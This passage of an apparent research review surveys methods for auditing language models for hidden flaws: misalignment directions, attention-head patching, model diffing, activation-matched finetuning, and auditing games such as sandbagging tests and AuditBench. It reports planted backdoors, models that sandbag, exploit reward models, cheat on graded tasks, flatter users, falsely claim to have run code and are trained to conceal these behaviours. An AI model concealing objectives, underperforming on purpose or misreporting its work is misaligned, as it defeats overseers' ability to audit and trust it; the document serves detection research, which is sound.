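OpenAI researchers found a similar structure with a sparse autoencoder (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The feature that most effectively steered the original model towards misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

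### One misalignment direction, or several?

If every misaligned model used the same direction, an auditor could learn it from one model and look for it in others. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a shared direction. They averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers, subtracted the average over aligned ones, and compared the resulting directions between models fine-tuned on different data. The cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from another model's activations also reduced the second model's misalignment.

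Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether such a direction is enough to cause broad misbehaviour. They gave Qwen3.5-27B and a copy fine-tuned on insecure code the same coding requests and averaged the difference in activations. Adding this difference to the original model produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tried. However, these were openly harmful requests, such as asking for malware, so the result partly shows that the model had stopped refusing. Betley and colleagues distinguish this from emergent misalignment, because their models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests.

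The agreement between directions may come from the data. The three training sets by Turner and colleagues differ in subject, but all consist of people asking for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added training sets in other formats and compared directions in two models with 32 billion weights:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
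|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same artistic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The directions are similar when the data formats are similar and different otherwise, even though the code version of the medical data contains the same bad advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. An auditor who searched for the medical direction would therefore probably have missed the model trained on insecure code.

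The prompts that trigger misbehaviour follow a similar pattern. Li and colleagues measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. For instance, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine is more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write a misleading medical summary.

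This also affects how an auditor should test for the flaw. If a model had learned to misbehave in code, questions phrased as requests for advice would measure the flaw poorly, even if they covered many subjects. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code.

Two other studies also provide evidence against a universal direction. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports directions specific to each domain in a related kind of misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes attempts to transfer directions between four families of models. The transferred directions reduced the spillover from training on code by 13 to 46 percentage points, but random directions of the same size did about as well.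 This suggests that the reduction came from a general disturbance rather than a shared mechanism.

### Five attention heads

Even if two models share a direction, different components could write it. Haseeb and Tahir investigated this in their three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on the medical, financial and sports data. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. Then, for each of the 368 attention heads before layer 23, they inserted that head's output from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this alone turned the activations in layer 23 towards the direction.

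Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in every copy. If each copy's top five were chosen at random, the expected number of heads shared by all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. But the copies aren't independent, because they share the same starting weights. If a head was already well placed to influence the tone of an answer, any of the three fine-tunings could easily make use of it.

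To test how the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir had each copy write answers while they replaced the outputs of its five top heads with those the heads would have produced in the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads (average) |
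|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Part of the flaw remains in every copy. The medical copy still gave 59% as many misaligned answers as before, and the other two about a quarter as many. What remains may pass through MLP blocks or later layers, neither of which the researchers searched, or through weaker heads and backups. The figures are imprecise because they come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. For the medical copy, the advantage over random heads could plausibly be from 2 to 20 percentage points. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a much larger model.

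The replacement also does not show that the flaw is stored in these five heads. A head's output depends on its input from earlier layers, and the replacement outputs came from a run of the original model, where those layers had not been fine-tuned either. The experiment therefore removed every effect of fine-tuning on the five heads' outputs, including effects caused by changes in earlier layers.

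The researchers also swapped the outputs of the three common heads between copies and measured how strongly each copy preferred bad answers to good ones. On average, heads from another copy restored 59% to 119% of the effect of a copy's own heads. So the heads have a similar effect in all three copies, at least after training on advice data. Whether the same heads matter after training on insecure code is unknown, and the low similarity between the directions gives some reason to doubt that they do.

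The broad flaw thus looks at least as concentrated as the narrow one, measured by attention heads. In Gaperon, the ten strongest of the early heads account for at most a quarter of the trigger's effect, while in Qwen five heads account for between 41% and 75% of the misaligned answers. The two figures measure different things in different models, and Haseeb and Tahir's method attributes to a head everything that passes through it, so the comparison doesn't establish that broad flaws generally have smaller circuits. It does show that an auditor can't infer a diffuse mechanism from a diverse set of bad outputs.

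### Is the circuit specific to the flaw?

A component might matter for a flaw only because the model uses it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used automated discovery to find circuits for six ordinary tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice questions, in five models. When they disabled a task's own circuit, its accuracy fell sharply. But it fell almost as much when they disabled another task's circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one discovery method and 5.4 for the other. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56, largely because they contained the same MLP blocks. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less, with an index of 0.23.

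Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. They were specific to their task, but their neurons varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for whole heads and MLP blocks.

These results weaken the evidence that Gaperon's triggers reuse language heads in particular. Lasnier and colleagues compared the overlap with that of random heads, but circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap far more than random ones. Comparing the trigger heads with the heads for a task unrelated to language would be a better test. The shared heads also have similar outputs within each language and dissimilar outputs between French and German, which is stronger evidence because there is no reason to expect this pattern from general-purpose heads.

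Haseeb and Tahir's controls with random heads rule out the possibility that any five heads from the same layers would have the same effect, but they don't show that the top five are dedicated to misalignment. Those heads could also be important for tone or advice in general. The answers remained coherent after the replacement, but this was to be expected, because the heads were given normal outputs from the original model instead of being switched off.

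One circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed examples of two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and ran automated discovery on the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 for addition and 0.70 for the boxes, which roughly matched or exceeded the scores of the single-task circuits. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit only 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. The faithfulness score did not show that automated discovery had combined two mechanisms.

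The same can happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with two names and sentences with three. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 of the pairs.

The usual methods for finding circuits average over many examples, which matters more for broad flaws than for narrow ones. A fixed trigger with a fixed effect gives researchers nearly identical examples, but "misaligned answers" include advice to take poison, praise for dictators and much else. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a separate circuit for each group. In their tests on ordinary tasks, the groups produced circuits that worked differently, although the researchers treat them as hypotheses, not proven mechanisms. If an auditor did this for emergent misalignment and found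 several circuits that each failed on the other groups' examples, the apparent single flaw would be a collection of narrower ones.

### Finding a place and editing it

Research on factual knowledge gives little support for the idea that locating a flaw will show an auditor where to repair it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues examined a popular method that uses activation patching to find the layer where a model recalls a fact, such as which city a building is in. They edited the weights of various layers to change the fact and tried to predict how well each edit would work. Knowing which layer they had edited was useful, but adding the patching result for that layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

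Patching identifies where a signal passes during a run, while an edit changes the weights that turn one signal into another. An edit may work just as well before or after the place where the signal is easiest to see. In Gaperon, for instance, the signal at the last position comes from heads in several earlier layers and has its main effect in the final MLP block.

Experiments on emergent misalignment support the same conclusion. In the Qwen2.5-14B study, removing the persona directions during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but three different edits to the weights of an already misaligned model did not remove the tendency. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the signal formed again in the same directions the edit had cleared.

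Training can also produce a flaw through a different route when one is blocked. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers suppressed selected internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment, but it returned in some models. They then restored the original model's activations for the prompt, one layer at a time. This reduced misalignment more in layers before the blocked one than at that layer or after it, which suggests that the new route began in an earlier layer.

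Fine-tuning on good examples seems to be a simpler repair. Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models on correct answers from a single combination of subject and task. Almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, even one unrelated to the original training. They needed to know that the model had a flaw, but not where in the network it was.

### Patching starts from a known behaviour

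In each of these experiments, the researchers could already produce the behaviour they wanted to explain. Kulumba and colleagues had the trigger, a version of each prompt with the trigger destroyed, and a measure of French versus English output. Without the trigger, they would have had no triggered run to take activations from. An auditor who patched components between two ordinary English prompts would learn how the model handles those prompts but nothing about the backdoor.

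Emergent misalignment doesn't require a secret trigger, so an auditor can find examples by asking questions. But Haseeb and Tahir needed 50 pairs of good and bad answers to compute the direction, and anyone who can sort a model's answers this way has already found the flaw. Automated discovery also requires someone to supply the examples and define the measure.

Auditors can still use patching to learn whether two symptoms have a common cause, which behavioural tests cannot show. Suppose a model gives reckless financial advice and writes insecure code. The auditor could find a circuit for each behaviour and check whether either circuit works for the other behaviour, as Rai and colleagues did with variants of a task. If neither does, fixing one problem may well leave the other unchanged.

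Patching between two models can remove the need for a matched harmless version of each prompt. Haseeb and Tahir patched between the fine-tuned model and the original while running both on the same text.

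## Can comparing a model with a reference model expose a flaw nobody has described?

Comparison with a reference model can begin before anyone has noticed a particular behaviour, whereas patching between two models cannot. This is because subtracting one model's activations or outputs from the other's removes what the two share, such as grammar and factual knowledge. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the main reason for this approach, which is that tests written by people cover only the risks that people have already thought of.

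Let δ(x) be the suspect model's activations on an input x minus the reference model's. Part of δ may be the same on every input, and part may appear on only a few. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 1 on every text, and a backdoor adds a vector of length 50 on one text in a million. When δ is averaged over many texts, the fine-tuning vector still has length 1, but the backdoor contributes only 0.00005. An auditor can therefore find a constant difference by averaging, but has to check inputs one by one to find a difference that appears on only a few.

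### A difference present on every input

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied the constant part. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and computed

δ̄ⱼ = average over x of [hⱼ(fine-tuned, x) − hⱼ(original, x)]

for each of the first five tokens, where hⱼ is the residual stream at token j in the model's middle layer.

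They turned these vectors into words in two ways. First, they applied the model's final output step directly to δ̄ⱼ, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Second, they inserted a scaled copy of δ̄ⱼ into a prompt that repeats one word, so that the model's next word tends to name whatever the vector represents. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding δ̄ⱼ to its activations while it answered 20 everyday requests. One model had been fine-tuned only on lists of numbers, chosen to give it a preference for cats. Its difference vector produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered, the model wrote a text about cats instead of a joke about a barista and a physicist.

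The study covers 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty were trained on invented documents containing false facts, six were trained on the kinds of bad advice that lead to emergent misalignment, six were trained to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the model with a preference for cats. GPT-5 tried to identify what each model had been trained for, using a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

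| Information given to the investigator | Prompts allowed | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the differences, the investigator did more than twice as well on the broad objective and, by the researchers' count, over 30 times as well on details. The second ratio is large mainly because the baseline score on details was close to zero.

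A grade of 2 is also a low standard for an audit. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the investigator could get a 2 by naming medicine as the subject, without noticing that the advice was bad. Using only the differences and no prompts, the investigator recognised misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models trained on bad advice. The constant difference mostly shows what the training data was about, so the auditor still has to find out whether the model learned anything harmful from it.

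Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations along δ̄ⱼ with the original model's. The fine-tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted unrelated text better.

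Mixing unrelated text into the training data should therefore weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers mixed 40,000 documents about a false fact with up to 80,000 unrelated ones. Adding as few as 4,000 unrelated documents weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 for any model. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama, so the trace weakened partly because the flaw itself was weaker. Ordinary chatbot training, which uses very varied data, left little or no trace.

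### Comparing outputs and weights

When relevant training documents are mixed with unrelated ones, some of the signal can still be found in the model's outputs. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, they list the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then rank all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The ranking can reveal a word such as "cake" whose tiny probability rises slightly in thousands of places, even if the model never writes it. This method found more relevant words than the activation differences did at every mixing ratio, including two unrelated documents for each relevant one. The investigator also got better grades when using it.

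Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. A single pass over ordinary text produced words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". However, Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor without the list could test recipes after seeing "chocolate", but would have little idea what to test after seeing "math" or "Tech". The choice of text also matters. One belief was about answers in Spanish, and the colour words related to it appeared only when the texts were in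 Spanish or several languages.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to make rare failures more common by exaggerating the difference between the two models' next-word scores during writing. Suppose fine-tuning raised the log-odds of a harmful next word from −12 to −9, which is still only a probability of about one in 8,000. If the auditor adds the difference of 3 twice more, the log-odds become −3 and the probability about 5%. According to Kocher and colleagues, the text may become incoherent before the amplification is strong enough to produce the word.

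A backdoor can leave a constant trace even though it changes the model's behaviour only on triggered inputs. In one of the models built by Petrowitsch and colleagues, a rare string makes the model bring up whales. Without the string, none of the model's answers mentioned whales, yet Diff Mining on ordinary text ranked "whale" first among about 72,000 words and word pieces. Another version of the same backdoor leaves almost no trace on ordinary text. In that version, Diff Mining ranked no whale word higher than 8,582nd, and the activation differences no longer revealed the whale topic either.

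Comparing weights does not depend on the text. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the strongest terms of ΔW in the matrices that write to the residual stream and translated each output direction u into words, correcting for how later layers transform it. Whales came first for both versions of the backdoor. They tested five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, each with and without the trace. In 11 of these 12 cases, a word naming the behaviour was among the first ten. The researchers chose the words that counted as naming the behaviour by looking at triggered answers, so an auditor would have to recognise the revealing word in a list that also contains "for", "the" and "who".

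### A difference confined to a few inputs

To find a confined difference in the activations, an auditor has to score each prompt separately. The obstacle is that fine-tuning changes activations at least slightly on almost every prompt, which could hide the few changes that matter. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of the ordinary changes by training the reference to imitate the suspect. They collect about 10,000 real chat prompts and adjust the reference's weights to minimise the average of

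Σ ‖h(ℓ, reference, x) − h(ℓ, suspect, x)‖²

where the sum runs over the layers ℓ. The reference learns how the suspect handles everyday requests. If none of the prompts comes near the trigger, it learns nothing about the backdoor. The auditor then gives every prompt in a separate test set the score

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h(ℓ, reference, x), h(ℓ, suspect, x))]

at the prompt's last token. The score is close to zero where the imitation succeeds and larger where it fails.

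The test set has 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject or in one style. A language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. In one suspect model, a message expressing an obsession with Harry Potter triggers a quotation from the villain Voldemort. Prompts merely about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored about three above. Neither kind triggers the backdoor, so an auditor reading the model's answers to them would have seen nothing unusual.

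Activation matching can also separate the parts of a composite trigger. Another suspect model gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Discussions of education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer were among the groups that stood out, each about three standard deviations above average.

The table gives the results for all 12 suspects, which have 7 to 9 billion weights. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most closely related to the flaw come first. The last column compares prompts that contain the trigger, or meet the condition for the flaw, with ordinary prompts.

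| Flaw | Suspects | Ranking score | Score for random order | Standard deviations above ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 | 7–205 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| Cheating on graded programming tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics, Qwen2.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
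| Censorship of Chinese political topics, DeepSeek | 1 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

Censorship gave the weakest results. For DeepSeek, none of the ten highest-scoring groups were related to the flaw. The perfect score for cheating is limited evidence because only one group in the test set was relevant. The suspect's last round of training also consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so the reference may have failed to imitate it on prompts about grading simply because the training focused on them.

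Two of the backdoors use a memorised string as their trigger, with no related prompts to test. No group identified the string, but requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats stood out, because the string is meant to unlock such requests. Part of this difference between the models may be unrelated to the backdoors, because the reference model had learned to refuse harmful requests in separate training.

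Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether some groups score highly for any suspect by judging each suspect's ranking against the groups relevant to the other suspects' flaws. In most cases, the ranking did no better than chance, and most exceptions involved pairs of models with similar flaws, such as the two with memorised strings.

### One sample in 512

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, described earlier, depends on backdoored models reproducing their training data. To see how much this would help with the Harry Potter backdoor, Haselhorst and colleagues had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", was related to the planted topic. The scanner's search for recurring strings would have missed a clue that occurs only once, although this experiment did not test the full scanner.

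The researchers scored the 512 texts by the distance between the two models' activations, and the question about the book ranked second. The first and third texts, a number and a line of arithmetic, were unrelated to the flaw. To find the clue, an auditor would have had to read two texts and take a harmless question about a children's book seriously. Because the check involved only one relevant text from one model, it shows that the two approaches can be combined but not how often this would work.

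### Why rarity can help

A rare flaw is hard to find by random testing, but its rarity helps activation matching because the prompts that the reference learns from are less likely to include it. If one prompt in a million comes near the trigger, a set of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. If one in 100 does, the set contains about 100, and the reference may learn to imitate the flaw along with everything else, leaving no difference to detect. The method would therefore be poorly suited to finding habitual flattery, and Haselhorst and colleagues exclude flaws without a narrow condition from its scope.

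Rarity still makes it harder to find a suitable test prompt, but a prompt can score highly without setting off the backdoor. Suppose one message in 100,000 expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, while one in 5,000 mentions him. By the 3/p rule, an auditor needs about 300,000 random messages to include one that sets off the backdoor, but only 15,000 to include one that mentions Harry Potter. The test set also doesn't have to resemble real use. With 518 groups of equal size, a subject that users hardly ever raise gets as many prompts as cooking. Computing the score requires no written answer, so the auditor doesn't have to recognise the flaw in one, but still has to interpret the ranking.

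The auditor could also choose new prompts based on earlier results. Researchers at Google DeepMind point out that comparing two models on a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences, so they have a language model write its own prompts and follow up on any difference in the answers. Haselhorst and colleagues propose a similar loop using their score but have not tested it.

### How quickly does a model pick up the behaviour?

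Another comparison looks at what two models learn. A model that already misbehaves under some unknown condition may need less training to misbehave everywhere than a model that has never done so. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test this by fine-tuning the suspect on a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, without the condition that normally brings it out. They update only a random share of the trainable weights and usually stop after 100 steps. They then compute

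recovered elicitability = score after training a share of the weights / score after training all of them

where the score measures how strongly the behaviour shows in answers to new prompts. The auditor repeats this with a control model, or with examples of other behaviours. The share matters because almost any model learns the behaviour when all the weights can change, and none learns it when too few can.

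Kane and colleagues planted a different behaviour in each of five copies of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. Each copy misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One copy, for example, ignored obvious dangers in the user's plans. Ten prompting techniques meant to bring out the hidden behaviour did not distinguish these models from controls. When the researchers trained 5% of the weights, all five models learned their own hidden behaviour faster than the controls did.

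Without control models, the method identified four of the five models by comparing how readily each one learned the five behaviours. It missed the model that stopped partway through long lists of tasks, a habit that none of the five learned well from limited training.

The researchers also tested seven models from AuditBench, the collection by Sheshadri and colleagues, and the method separated all of them. For these models, the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For example, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation quickly learned to argue for releasing advanced AI without safety reviews. But the researchers had started with 13 models and removed six whose behaviour was either not clear enough or not clearly more common than in the original model. Those six include the models that flatter users, agree with users' mistakes and subtly promote themselves, so the result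 is no evidence about diffuse habits of this kind.

Two tests involved flaws that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma-3-27B sometimes writes as if in distress after several rounds of conversation, and it relearned this from limited training more readily than two other models did. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. After training limited to 5% of the weights, its recovered elicitability was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An extensive search over prompts had not found either of the latter two behaviours in the model. The Qwen test had no control model, so the false claims may have scored higher only because they are easier to learn. They look much like normal answers, while outbursts and drug recommendations go against the model's safety training.

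Limited-parameter fine-tuning cannot find a flaw that nobody has described, because the auditor needs examples of something close to it. Its advantage is that the auditor does not need to know the trigger, though the method does not recover it. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a flaw.

### What if the reference has the flaw too?

Subtraction also cancels any flaw that the two models share. If both have the same backdoor, for instance, the reference model will match the suspect model on triggered prompts as well as on ordinary ones.

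An auditor can reduce this risk by using an earlier version of the model as the reference, but ordinary training then accounts for more of the difference. Minder and colleagues tried this with models that had learned false facts, using the version from before chatbot training as the reference. The investigator did about as well as it had previously, because the trace of the narrow training was strong enough to stand out. The censorship results for Qwen2.5 also come from a comparison with the version before chatbot training. Chinese political topics stood out there but not in a similar pair of Llama-2 models, which suggests that Qwen's own later training is the cause, though the comparison cannot show whether anyone intended it.

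A reference model from another developer is less likely to share the flaw, but harder to compare. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their backdoor tests on Qwen models with a Llama model as the reference. The ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, still above the 0.28 expected from a random order. Few or none of the ten highest-scoring groups were relevant. Part of the drop may come from the procedure, because the two models' activations have different lengths and the researchers matched them in only one layer.

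The access each method requires also limits its use. Activation matching requires the suspect's activations and a reference that the auditor can train. Limited-parameter fine-tuning requires permission to train the suspect. Diff Mining needs only next-token scores, provided both models divide text into the same tokens.

### Telling a flaw from ordinary training

Even with a clean reference model, most of what fine-tuning changes may be harmless. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a test on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Two comparison methods reported real differences from the original model, but these were side effects of the fine-tuning, and neither method's output mentioned gender. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* criticises existing comparisons for the same reason. It proposes keeping only the strongest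 term of each weight difference, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where it finds that the changes in behaviour are concentrated.

Khilar compared two unrelated, harmless fine-tunings of a model. For each, he ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly the change in weights acted on each token, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. A token therefore often scores high only because any fine-tuning of that model affects it. To correct for this, Khilar fine-tuned about five clean copies and expressed each token's score in the suspect model as a number of standard deviations above its average in the clean copies. Without this step, his method for recovering triggers found nothing.

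Barez and colleagues describe a way to separate the new model's effect on SAE features from the new data's effect. Researchers take an SAE trained on the original model and train it further in stages, first changing only the data, then only the model, and finally both. This requires the fine-tuning data, which outside auditors rarely have.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used a stricter control. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Comparing its weights with the original model's produced words such as "illegal" and "cannot", but the control, which always refuses, produced similar words, so they were not evidence of the backdoor. The researchers also searched for the trigger by checking which tokens the changed weights now respond to most strongly. For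 some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second in the entire vocabulary, but it ranked just as high in the control, where it does nothing. An auditor who finds a candidate trigger this way still has to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

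## Which methods succeed when all are tried on the same models?

Most of the studies above test one method on models that the same researchers built, so their success rates are hard to compare. An auditing game allows a fairer comparison. One group plants a flaw in a model, and another group, which does not know what the flaw is, looks for it with a fixed set of tools and a time limit.

### Games between human teams

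In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early game of this kind on a model they had trained to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams detected the objective. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

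The auditors did badly in a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could recognise sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give any model distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

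A blue team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models. With another 80 hours and the option to fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer removed the flaw from every sandbagger, restoring full performance. It was less reliable for detecting the flaw because it sometimes improved the benign models too.

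The sandbagging was common on the affected tests, since only the password switched it off. It was hard to recognise because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and few models, so their game cannot give reliable success rates for each method.

### AuditBench

Human auditors are expensive and cannot fairly test a second method on a model once they know its flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator in AuditBench. They planted each of 14 behaviours by fine-tuning models on either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour as something researchers had observed in this model. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives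 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator can chat with the suspect model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also has an extra tool. It makes its ten guesses after it has written 25,000 tokens. Each configuration is run 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 audits per configuration.

| Tool added to chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
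| Writing the user's messages, many at once | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer from a given opening, many at once | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Each takes the suspect model out of its usual role, for instance by having it write what a user might say instead of an answer. These techniques did not help on their own (fifth row), but they did when another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts per call and returned all the results together. This batching also makes the comparison uneven. The budget counts the investigator's words but not the suspect's answers, so an investigator with one of these tools can see far more of the suspect's output than one that only chats.

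The five white-box tools are two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations directly into words, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Among models with the weaker training against confession, those that had learned from documents had an average success rate of 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. For those that had learned from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. With the stronger training, success rates were 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

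Even the gain of 6.7 points depends on only a few behaviours. One model in that group is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. Chat alone revealed this scepticism in one of 16 runs, the SAE in eight and the activation oracle in 14. The group has 14 models with 16 runs each, so the oracle's 13 extra successes over chat add 13/224, or 5.8 points, to its average. Two of the black-box tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

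The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle also read activations from only 50 fixed, general prompts. If none of these prompts resembles the situation that triggers the behaviour, those activations may contain no trace of it. AuditBench also leaves out several methods described in earlier sections, including attribution, supervised probes, circuit analysis and comparison with a reference model.

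### Behaviours in ordinary answers and in special contexts

Some of the 14 behaviours appear in many ordinary answers, while others appear only with a particular subject or user. This difference roughly separates flaws that are diffuse over the inputs from localized ones.

| Behaviour | When it shows | Found with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, emotional bonding, self-promotion | In ordinary answers | Reliably |
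| Withholding information to protect animals | When a user might harm animals | 60 of 64 audits |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | When a user makes a mistake | 17 of 64 audits |
| Scepticism towards AI regulation | When discussing specific legislation | 1 of 16 audits, on one model |
| Only positive feedback | When the user is a researcher at Anthropic | Rarely |

Sheshadri and colleagues also say that a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests may appear only in discussions of policy.

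The first and last rows fit the expectation that behavioural testing finds diffuse flaws more easily. Concern for animals does not fit, because the investigator found it almost every time even though it depends on the subject. This is probably because animals come up readily when someone probes a model's values, so the flaw shows more often in an audit than in ordinary use. Agreeing with mistaken users is harder to classify, because mistakes are common in real conversations but an investigator who makes none will not see the flaw.

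This comparison is only suggestive. AuditBench was not built to vary localization, and its behaviours also differ in subject, strength and subtlety.

A tool can reveal a localized flaw without a lucky guess, as it did for models that give Anthropic researchers positive feedback. None of the white-box tools helped. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Like Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoor scanner, this method gets the model to reproduce some of its training data.

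### Evidence that the investigator fails to use

A tool can produce good evidence without leading the investigator to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

Investigators often ignore a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never called it. The plain version led to success in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the many-prompt version reliably exposed.

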